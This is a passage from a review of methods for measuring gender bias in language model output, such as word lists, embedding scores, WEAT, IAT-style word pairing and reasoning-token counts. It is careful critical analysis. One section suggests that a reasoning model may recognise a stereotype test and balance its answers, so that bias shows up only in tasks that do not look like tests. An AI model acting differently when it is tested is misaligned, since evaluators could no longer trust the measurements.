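The word list contains nine male terms ("he", "him", "his", "himself", "he's", "man", "men", "boy" and "boys") and their nine female counterparts. A text counts as male if it contains more male terms than female ones, and as neutral if it contains neither.

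The two embedding scores begin with b for every word. A plain average would be close to zero for almost any text because most words are neutral, so Dhamala and colleagues combined the scores in two other ways:

Gender-Max = the b of the word with the largest |b|

Gender-Wavg = Σ sgn(b) b² / Σ |b|

Here sgn(b) is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. Gender-Max uses only the most gendered word, and Gender-Wavg gives more weight to strongly gendered words. In both cases, a text counts as female if it scores 0.25 or above and as male if it scores −0.25 or below. Dhamala and colleagues chose these thresholds by trying the scores on a few texts of known gender.

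The vectors come from the debiased version of word2vec. With the original vectors, a text could count as male just because it mentioned engineering. Debiasing moves words such as "engineering" towards zero on the gender direction but leaves words such as "actress" gendered. Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the gender information remains elsewhere in the vectors, but that matters less here because the score uses only one direction. The embedding scores therefore mostly measure how often a text mentions each gender, as the word list does, rather than how stereotypically it describes them.

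### How the result can reverse

Only 6.57% of the texts counted as male or female. The published counts show that this figure is for Gender-Max, and the word list gives 5.0%. Some of the results, as the number of male texts to the number of female texts, were:

| Source and field | Word list | Gender-Wavg | Gender-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, science and technology | 55 : 8 | 57 : 15 | 58 : 20 |
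| BERT, healthcare and medicine | 18 : 37 | 17 : 43 | 24 : 58 |
| GPT-2, arts and entertainment | 276 : 125 | 289 : 139 | 338 : 156 |
| BERT, arts and entertainment | 104 : 68 | 122 : 104 | 133 : 153 |
| Wikipedia, industry and manufacturing | 23 : 17 | 25 : 31 | 29 : 36 |

The strongest patterns held for all three scores, which labeled more texts male than female in science and technology and more female than male in healthcare. This was true for all five sets of generated texts and for Wikipedia. But in three of the 24 combinations of source and field, the word list labeled more texts male while Gender-Max labeled more female. The largest of these disagreements was for BERT on arts and entertainment.

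Two invented sentences show how this can happen. Let "actress" score 0.6, "he" −0.5, "his" −0.4 and every other word 0:

| Sentence | Word list | Gender-Wavg | Gender-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actress trained in Paris for two years. | Neutral | Female (0.60) | Female (0.60) |
| He played opposite the actress in three films and wrote his own songs. | Male | Neutral (−0.03) | Female (0.60) |

In the first sentence, the word list finds nothing because it doesn't include "actress". In the second, it finds two male terms, but Gender-Max ignores both because "actress" has a higher score. Gender-Max can therefore give a female label to texts that the list missed or counted as male.

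For BERT on arts and entertainment, switching from the word list to Gender-Max raises the number of male texts by 29 and the number of female texts by 85. The published figures do not show which words caused these increases. "Actress" is a likely candidate because it signals gender more strongly than "actor", which writers use for both men and women. The list's omission of terms such as "mother" and "daughter" could also contribute, but it omits "father" and "son" too.

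The reversal is weak evidence of a female majority. If the texts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Gender-Max's 133 to 153 about one time in four, but a gap as large as the word list's 104 to 68 less than one time in 100. So the word list indicates that BERT wrote more male texts in this field, while the Gender-Max result is inconclusive.

Dhamala and colleagues average the male-to-female ratio over the four fields and get 3.18 for GPT-2, 2.29 for Wikipedia and 1.25 for BERT. Science and technology dominates these averages because it has so few female texts. Adding up the Gender-Max counts instead gives BERT a slight female majority, with 290 female texts and 264 male ones. GPT-2 still has the highest ratio, at 2.18.

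These models are now history, and newer ones can behave quite differently, as Chen and colleagues' stories showed.

### Checking the scores against human labels

Dhamala and colleagues asked online workers whether each of 1,020 of the profession texts conveyed a male, female or neutral gender. At least three workers saw each text, and a label counted only if most of them agreed on it. The table compares these labels with the three scores. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rank order, and the last two columns cover only texts that the workers labelled neutral or that the method classed as neutral:

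| Score | Correlation | Accuracy | Recall, neutral | Precision, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.88 | 84.7% | 92.5% | 60.0% |
| Gender-Wavg | 0.92 | 89.0% | 78.0% | 72.9% |
| Gender-Max | 0.91 | 91.3% | 76.6% | 87.7% |

The word list missed many gendered texts. According to the workers, 40% of the texts it classed as neutral were gendered. Gender-Max found most of these but also assigned a gender to 23% of the neutral texts. Most of the word list's errors were male texts classed as neutral, while the embedding scores more often classed neutral texts as male. A longer list with words such as "actress" and "father" might close much of the gap, but Dhamala and colleagues did not test one.

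The accuracy figures don't apply to the whole collection. The sample included texts from the full range of scores, and the published figures imply that less than 30% of it was neutral, whereas Gender-Max classed over 93% of the whole collection as neutral. Gender-Max assigned a gender to 23% of the neutral texts in the sample. It can't have done so at that rate across the collection, because it assigned a gender to only 6.57% of all texts. The neutral texts in the sample were evidently harder to classify than those in the collection as a whole.

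If Gender-Max wrongly assigned a gender to just 2% of the neutral texts in the whole collection, these errors would make up more than a quarter of the texts it classed as male or female. The workers judged only which gender a text conveyed, so their agreement with the scores doesn't show that either method detects bias.

### WEAT on words from reference letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, used an outside embedding to look for stereotypes in letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model. They took biographies from Wikipedia and made a male and a female version of each by changing the names and pronouns. The models then wrote recommendation letters from them, which gave 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. The analysis had four steps:

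1. For each noun and adjective, calculate the odds ratio between letters for men and letters for women.
2. Take the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of each gender.
3. Keep those that fit one of nine trait lexicons, such as leadership, ability or communal traits.
4. Run WEAT with the remaining words as targets. The attributes are either male and female names or career and family words.

The words typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "beauty", "warm" and "emotional", but also "trailblazer". Those typical of its letters for men included "expert" and "integrity", but also "kind" and "humble". The WEAT scores were:

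| Model | Words | Male and female names | Career and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nouns | 0.393 | 0.901 |
| ChatGPT | Adjectives | 0.493 | 0.535 |
| Alpaca | Nouns | 0.579 | 0.419 |
| Alpaca | Adjectives | 1.009 | 0.419 |

All eight scores are positive, so the words typical of men's letters were more strongly associated with male names and career words than the words typical of women's letters were. Wan and colleagues call the associations significant but give no p-values. If these are ordinary WEAT effect sizes, ten words per gender are too few to distinguish most of them from chance. About 95% of random splits of 20 words would give a score between −0.9 and 0.9, and six of the eight scores are well within that range. The third step leaves even fewer words, which makes the range wider.

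Some of the association may also come from what the words mean. "Father" and "mother" were among ChatGPT's most typical nouns for men and women, and both are in the lexicon for personal life. Including both in the test would raise the score for names even if the letters contained no stereotypes.

The same study contains better evidence of bias, which doesn't depend on an outside embedding. Wan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise agentic sentences and found a larger share of them in the letters for men. The difference was more than ten times its standard error for ChatGPT and more than eight times for Alpaca. Like Wan and Chang's later classifier, this one learned from examples written by ChatGPT, but the comparison used every sentence in thousands of letters instead of a few selected words.

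### Recent uses on closed models

Islam repeated Wan and colleagues' procedure on the larger set of persuasive messages about energy policy described earlier. The scores for career and family words were much lower than Wan and colleagues':

| Model | Nouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.184 | 0.004 |
| Mistral Large | 0.218 | 0.165 |

A second test, using words related to power and support, gave scores below 0.08 for all three models. Islam describes the associations as consistent because every score is positive. But if the scores are effect sizes, most are close to zero, and chance could easily produce all of them. The main text gives no p-values and does not name the embedding, so it is hard to tell whether the drop since 2023 comes from the models, the type of text or the calculation.

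The selected words also look noisy. "Midwest" and "southeast" were among the adjectives most typical of Llama's messages to men, although the prompts named each region equally often for men and women. With only 220 messages to each gender, a word can reach the top ten by chance. Islam's counts of hedges and words of certainty, which cover every message, are much stronger evidence of a gender difference.

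Guilbeault and Desikan used far more data and checked their results with several embeddings. They studied whether abstract ideas have male associations. Their data came from a word game in which people and three models, including the closed Claude 3.5 Haiku, named the first three words that came to mind for each of more than 10,000 cue words. The scoring took three steps:

1. Build a gender direction from five pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", by averaging the differences between their vectors.
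2. Score every answer by its cosine similarity to this direction, and average the scores for each cue.
3. Calculate the correlation between this average and how concrete people had rated the cue.

A negative correlation means that abstract cues, such as "justice", led to answers with more male associations. The average correlation over the twelve embeddings was −0.18 for Claude, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.18 for people. Of the 60 correlations, which also cover a second set of human answers, 51 were negative and significant. Three were positive and significant, all from the ConceptNet embedding. ConceptNet also draws on expert knowledge about how concepts are related. A tester who had used only ConceptNet would have reached the opposite conclusion about some of the models.

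Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that the models have internalised a link between men and abstraction, but a bias in the embeddings could also explain the result. In a separate part of the study, all twelve embeddings placed abstract words and phrases closer to the male end of the direction, with an average correlation of −0.17. If abstract cues lead to abstract answers, the embeddings will score those answers as more male even if Claude has no gender association. Using twelve embeddings reduces the effect of any one embedding's quirks but does not correct for a bias they all share.

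Comparing respondents under the same embedding is more informative. With OpenAI's embedding, the correlation was −0.35 for Llama and −0.21 for people. The embedding's bias affects both, so the gap must reflect a difference between Llama's answers and people's. But that difference may not concern gender, since Llama could give more abstract answers to abstract cues than people do.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) also used a closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, to draft the job postings for the WEAT analysis described earlier. They told Gemini which postings to make agentic and which communal, then edited the drafts and checked them against Gaucher's word lists. Because they chose the difference in wording themselves, the WEAT scores are not evidence of bias in Gemini.

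### Training new vectors on the output

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, trained their own word2vec vectors on GPT-3 stories and book excerpts. To generate the stories, they took 2,154 characters from 402 novels and other books, chose ten sentences about each character, and had GPT-3 continue every sentence five times. The training text contained 161 million tokens of stories and 32 million tokens of excerpts from the same books.

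For each main character, a program collected the verbs and adjectives that described the character. Lucy and Bamman then used the vectors to measure how similar these words were to lists of words for appearance and intellect. They decided against counting listed words because common words such as "want" would dominate the result and related words outside the lists would be missed.

Power needed a different calculation, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" appear in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. Lucy and Bamman subtracted the average vector for 141 words of weakness from the average for 113 words of strength, and measured each word's cosine similarity to the resulting direction:

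power(w) = cos(**w**, mean of strong words − mean of weak words)

Lucy and Bamman also compared 7,334 GPT-3 stories in matched pairs. The two stories in each pair continued the same sentence, one with a feminine main character and the other with a masculine one. The stories still emphasized appearance more for feminine characters and power more for masculine ones, but the difference in intellect disappeared. Even when the prompt used a powerful verb for the character, feminine characters scored lower on power than the average masculine character.

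This design greatly reduces the problem of imported associations. The vectors only measure how similar a description is to words such as "strong", and the gender difference comes from which words GPT-3 used for which characters. But human authors wrote about a sixth of the text used to train the vectors, so the vectors reflect their language as well as GPT-3's. A tester running WEAT on a closed model's writing would have to exclude human-written text from the training data.

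The main difficulty is getting enough text. Lucy and Bamman needed over 100,000 stories, and their 161 million tokens are still about one five-thousandth of the text used to train the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested. With so little text, the vectors for rare words are unreliable. For common words, a co-occurrence score such as Bordia and Bowman's can show whether "nurse" appears more often near female terms than male ones, without any training.

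### Access, cost and repeatability

The table compares these options with word lists and with tests on a model's own vectors:

| Method | Access to the tested model | Main cost | Needed to repeat the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Output text | Choosing and checking the words | Texts, list and matching code |
| Downloaded outside embedding | Output text | Checking the embedding's own bias | Texts, word sets and the exact vector file |
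| Embedding service | Output text | A fee for each text, plus the same checks | Texts, word sets and the same version of the service |
| New vectors trained on output | A very large sample of output text | Generating the text | Texts and the trained vectors |
| WEAT or SEAT on own vectors | Hidden states | Running the model | Weights, word sets, templates, layer and pooling rule |

A word list and a downloaded embedding can both score thousands of texts on an ordinary laptop. An embedding covers words that nobody thought to list, but its scores are harder to explain than a list's matches. For example, if "midwest" gets a male score, the reason is somewhere in the billions of words of text used to train the embedding.

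Scores from an embedding service are the hardest to reproduce because the company can change or withdraw the service. Training new vectors isn't fully repeatable either, since word2vec starts from random numbers and gives slightly different vectors each time, but publishing the finished vectors solves this.

One advantage of testing a model's own vectors is that another team can repeat the whole experiment years later if the developer has published the weights. This is often impossible with a closed model.

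For most studies of closed models, a word list is the better starting point, and an outside embedding is most useful for finding words the list missed. A tester who relies on embedding scores should first remove names, pronouns and other neutral gendered terms, then compare texts from matched prompts using several embeddings. It also helps to score human-written texts the same way, because a pattern that appears equally in human and model texts may come from the embedding.

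## What each method can show about implicit associations

Researchers often describe the results of word counts and vector tests as evidence of "implicit" bias. In psychology, "implicit" usually refers to associations that people don't state and may not notice. For a language model, it can mean at least three things, and a method that detects one may miss the others.

### Three meanings of "implicit"

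An association can be implicit in the sense that no sentence states it. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, give the examples "get mommy from the kitchen" and "daddy is still at the office". Neither sentence claims that women belong at home or men at work, but a text with many such sentences puts female words near home words and male words near work words. They ran WEAT on vectors trained on seven collections of English conversations, books, films and television programmes, with more than 65 million words in total, and found gender stereotypes in every collection. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, argue that researchers can use embeddings to identify subtle biases that writers may not communicate explicitly.

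Bias can also be implicit in a pattern that appears only across many outputs. In the bedtime stories described earlier, for example, the stories for sons had relatively more agency words, but this was visible only in the totals over thousands of stories.

In the third meaning, a model rejects a stereotype when asked about it directly but follows it in an indirect task. For example, it might deny that men make better managers and then choose Ben over Julia to run a management workshop.

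| Meaning of "implicit" | Can word counts detect it? | Can WEAT and SEAT detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence states the association | Partly, by counting which words occur near male and female terms | Yes, in a collection of texts or in an open model's vectors |
| No single output shows the pattern | Yes | Only with an outside embedding or vectors trained on the outputs |
| The model rejects the stereotype when asked | Only together with direct questions | Only together with direct questions |

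Vectors are better at detecting unstated associations because they combine information from every context in which a word appears. Caliskan and colleagues note that raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results in earlier pilot experiments. WEAT on static embeddings shows an association in the training text, while SEAT shows one in the vectors of a particular model.

None of these meanings requires a model to be unaware of anything, which fits the advice of Greenwald and colleagues to read "implicit" as "indirectly measured". Researchers rarely say which meaning they intend. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies the term to word associations, generated text and decisions alike.

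### Why vector similarity resembles reaction time

WEAT copies the structure of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) but uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time. Neither test relies on stated opinions, and their results also agree in direction, as described earlier.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe the view, which has gained support in psychology over the last decade, that people form implicit associations by learning which things tend to occur together, whatever they consciously believe. Embedding models also learn from which words occur together.

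In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, Hauser and Schwarz (2022) tested words that have no strong positive or negative meaning of their own. "Cause" often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near words such as "peace" and "health". People rated the words as neutral, but reaction-time tests showed negative associations for words like "cause" and positive ones for words like "restore". This suggests that often appearing near positive or negative words may be enough to give a word an implicit association.

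Results are more mixed when word vectors are compared directly with reaction times. *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, by Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, cites a 2023 study by Bhatia and Walasek in which WEAT scores correlated with IAT results at 0.36. Associations in language were also more closely related to implicit attitudes than to self-reported ones.

Porshnev and colleagues analysed the gender and career IAT results of 802,070 people. They compared the average reaction time for each pair of words with the distance between those words in 25 language models, tested in 675 variants. If vector similarity works like reaction time, people should respond more slowly to pairs of words that are further apart. The strongest correlation was 0.659, for Llama 2 7B, and the best word2vec model reached 0.597.

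These figures are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the correlations. Most of the simpler models gave correlations in the expected direction, but in the large language models and GloVe, greater distance between words went with faster responses. The GloVe result is a problem for the analogy because Caliskan and colleagues used that type of embedding.

Porshnev and colleagues suspect that the names in the test contribute to the reversal, because people sort names faster than other words and large language models place names closer to the category words. But this does not explain the reversal, because under the analogy people should sort closer words faster. WEAT may still match the average IAT result, since it compares whole sets of words and does not predict the time for each one.

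### Where the comparison breaks down

Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" in WEAT are words. IAT participants have to respond quickly, which leaves them little time to adjust their answers. An embedding is a fixed table of numbers, so it involves no response, time pressure or self-control. WEAT can therefore measure how strong an association is, but nothing in it corresponds to an association being automatic in a person.

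An embedding also combines many people's writing, so it reflects the average associations of a society better than those of one person. The same may be true of the IAT. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports that the link between implicit attitudes and behaviour towards other groups is usually modest for individuals but considerably stronger when researchers compare geographic areas. This supports Charlesworth and colleagues' interpretation of embeddings as evidence of a society's shared stereotypes.

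Another objection is that people also state their prejudices openly, and those statements are part of the training text. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, argue that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias for this reason. They separated the two kinds of bias in English and Chinese text from Wikipedia and social media, using a simple rule:

- A sentence that evaluates a whole category, such as "Flowers are beautiful", counts as explicit.
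- A sentence that evaluates a member of the category, such as "Roses are beautiful", counts as implicit.

A program then rated the sentiment of each sentence. In English Wikipedia, the explicit sentences favoured African Americans over European Americans, while the implicit ones favoured European Americans. When Wang and colleagues removed the explicit sentences and ran WEAT on the remaining text, most scores changed significantly.

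The experiment shows that WEAT scores depend on the kind of statement in the text, but the rule for sorting the statements is questionable. Under an equivalent rule for gender, "Emily is hopeless at maths" would count as implicit, although the writer states the opinion openly. Wang and colleagues also did not test a gender stereotype, so it is unknown how large the problem is for gender tests about careers or science.

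Neither WEAT nor the IAT can distinguish knowledge of a gender difference from approval of it, because accurate information about the world also registers as an association. WEAT scores for occupations closely follow women's share of the workforce. Charlesworth and colleagues explain that, because about 52% of women and 75% of men worldwide are in the labour force, a text that described this accurately would link men more strongly with work, even though most women work too. In the IAT, a person may respond faster to "Ben" and "office" simply from knowing who usually works in offices.

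Agreement with the IAT is only as informative as the IAT itself. Individual IAT scores are imprecise, as described earlier, but this matters less for WEAT because its scores are compared with averages over many people, in which random errors largely cancel out. The more serious dispute is about what the averages mean. Apsel and Jones note that IAT scores consistently correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. Some psychologists attribute this to hidden personal attitudes and others to patterns in the environment. If the second group is right, WEAT and the IAT may agree because both reflect the same culture, and a high score on either is weak evidence of anyone's prejudice.

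### Asking a model to pair words

Bai and colleagues developed a version of the IAT that works on closed models because it needs only their output. Their prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "home", "wedding", "salary" and "office", and tells it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score for this example is:

score = (share of family words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

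The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one test of science and the humanities, GPT-4 gave "boy" to five of the seven science subjects and "girl" to five of the seven humanities subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A model that randomly gave each label to seven words would score at least this high about one time in seven, so Bai and colleagues averaged the scores from 50 runs of each version of a test.

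The paper's worked example divides by the number of words in each category, as above, but the formula printed beside it divides by the number of words given to each name. If Julia gets three of the seven family words and Ben gets six of the seven career words, dividing by category gives 0.29 and dividing by name gives 0.35. Apsel and Jones, who later repeated the test, divided by category.

Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes on eight models in 2024. Their supplementary results include separate scores for each gender test and for different versions of the prompt:

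| Model | Science | Power | Career | Career, second prompt | Career, third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
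| Llama 2 7B | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 and the two Claude models had strong career associations with every prompt, but the prompt made a large difference for some models. Llama 2 70B, for example, had practically no career association with the first prompt and a strong one with the third. Bai and colleagues write that all eight models reproduced the association between boys and science, but with the main prompt, the 95% intervals for the three smallest models include zero.

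GPT-4 appeared much less biased when asked directly. On a standard set of questions about gender that didn't give enough information for an answer, it correctly declined to choose 99.8% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people. This contrast is good evidence of implicit bias in the third sense.

GPT-4's word pairings are weaker evidence that it holds a hidden belief. The prompt requires a name for every word and offers no neutral option, so a model could treat the task as word matching and draw on common stereotypes it has learned. The pairs also appear openly in the answer. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with IAT scores, and say that indirect measurement does not imply an unconscious state in models or people.

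Jessica (2024), in the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, found the preprint of the study useful but its result unsurprising. Safety training mainly changes a model's responses to prompts like those used in the training, so associations learned from the original training text can reappear in responses to other prompts. Jessica adds that some of these associations are accurate or useful, such as a stronger link between women and yoga, and that the size of the effect depends on which prompts a researcher chooses. The results for Llama 2 70B support the point about prompt choice. Jessica suggests giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to use models for, such as ranking applicants' résumés.

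### Comparison with vectors and decisions

Bai and colleagues also checked whether their word-pairing scores agreed with vector tests. They couldn't access GPT-4's vectors, so they used two embedding models from OpenAI as stand-ins. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after they averaged the scores across prompts for each stereotype.

The second figure is a correlation between separate systems, GPT-4 and the embedding models, so it is only weak evidence about what GPT-4's own vectors contain. Stereotypes that score high in GPT-4 also tend to score high in the embedding models, which could be because both learned from similar text. With Llama 3 8B, whose vectors are open, the two scores agreed for averages over stereotypes but not for individual prompts. The agreement was closer for the middle layers, so a SEAT study that uses only the last layer may miss some of the relevant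 associations.

To test for bias in decisions, Bai and colleagues had a model write short profiles of two people and then assign them to roles. In one version, Julia and Ben are a married couple running workshops on weddings and on management, and the model has to suggest who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. The bias was smaller when they asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 said yes to female students studying science 91% of the time and to those studying the humanities 100% of the time.

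GPT-4's word pairs also predicted its decisions. Across all the stereotypes, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the chance of a stereotyped decision is 50% at a score of 0, it is about 73% at a score of 1. The vector scores predicted decisions less well, which fits the weak links that earlier studies found between embedding scores and behaviour.

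However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairs were part of the context for its decision. This alone could create a correlation. The decisions also closely resembled the word pairs in content, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the result applies to realistic decisions. Abdullah X's study of surnames, described earlier, used more realistic applications and found that strong associations had almost no effect on the outcome.

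### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they give an answer. Apsel and Jones repeated the word-pairing test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, including the three about gender. The average scores were:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
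|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The scores without reasoning confirm that newer models also show the bias Bai and colleagues found. Reasoning greatly reduced it in Claude and GPT but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. The reduction in Claude is more convincing than the one in GPT, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in the same Claude model but had to compare two different GPT models. The association between gender and careers showed the second-largest reduction of the 15 stereotypes.

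Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with Hauser and Schwarz's words, such as "cause" and "restore". The models rated these words as neutral but tended to pair them with good or bad words, depending on which kind they usually appear with. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency, so it does not seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may instead lead some models to apply the social values they learned in training.

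A low score from a reasoning model is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have weaker gender associations, or it may have recognised a test of stereotypes and balanced its answers. In the second case, the test works more like a direct question, and bias could still appear in a task that looks less like a test. Apsel and Jones raise the same possibility. Word counts in ordinary output, such as reference letters, are less prone to this problem because the prompt does not mention stereotypes or ask for a comparison.

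### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning also gives testers a possible counterpart to reaction time. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens that a model used for its reasoning before it sorted a name. Their test has four steps:

1. Give the model the lists of male names, female names, career words and family words.
2. Tell it always to sort men under career and women under family, or the other way round.
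3. Give it one name, such as "Steve", and ask for the category.
4. Compare the average number of reasoning tokens under the two instructions.

The instruction determines the correct answer, so the answers themselves don't reveal bias. In Lee and Lai's illustration, a model uses 64 reasoning tokens to sort the name "Steve" under career and 192 to sort it under family. The extra tokens correspond to the extra milliseconds people take in the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

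Lee and Lai ran ten tests, including three on gender, which covered careers, maths and science. On all three, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B used significantly more tokens when the instruction contradicted the stereotype. Across all ten tests, o3-mini used 53% more. Its counts are imprecise because OpenAI reported them only in multiples of 64, so true counts of 64 and 65 would appear as 64 and 128.

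Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, using more tokens when the instruction matched the gender stereotype. It showed the expected pattern for flowers and insects, so the method could detect ordinary associations in Claude. In its reasoning on the social tests, Claude often discussed the purpose of the task, and it mentioned the IAT by name 1,672 times. Most of these mentions came when the instruction went against the stereotype, which is when Claude used fewer tokens. This is evidence against the explanation that Claude used more tokens because it was discussing whether the stereotype was acceptable. Lee and Lai do not settle on a cause.

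The parallel with the IAT is also incomplete because people taking the IAT have to answer quickly, whereas the models could use as many tokens as they needed. A longer answer may mean only that the model repeated an unusual instruction to check it. Lee and Lai limit their claim to efficiency (how much processing a task takes) and do not treat the token count as evidence of unconscious or uncontrollable bias. For closed models, the test works only if the developer reports the number of reasoning tokens.

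There is some evidence that token counts behave like reaction times in other tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the two on questions that require finding the best explanation for a set of facts. Questions that took people longer also tended to take models more reasoning tokens, after adjustment for question length. The correlation was highly significant in GPT-OSS-120B, for example. This supports using token counts as a rough measure of difficulty, but sorting a name with a key press is a much faster and simpler task than finding an explanation.
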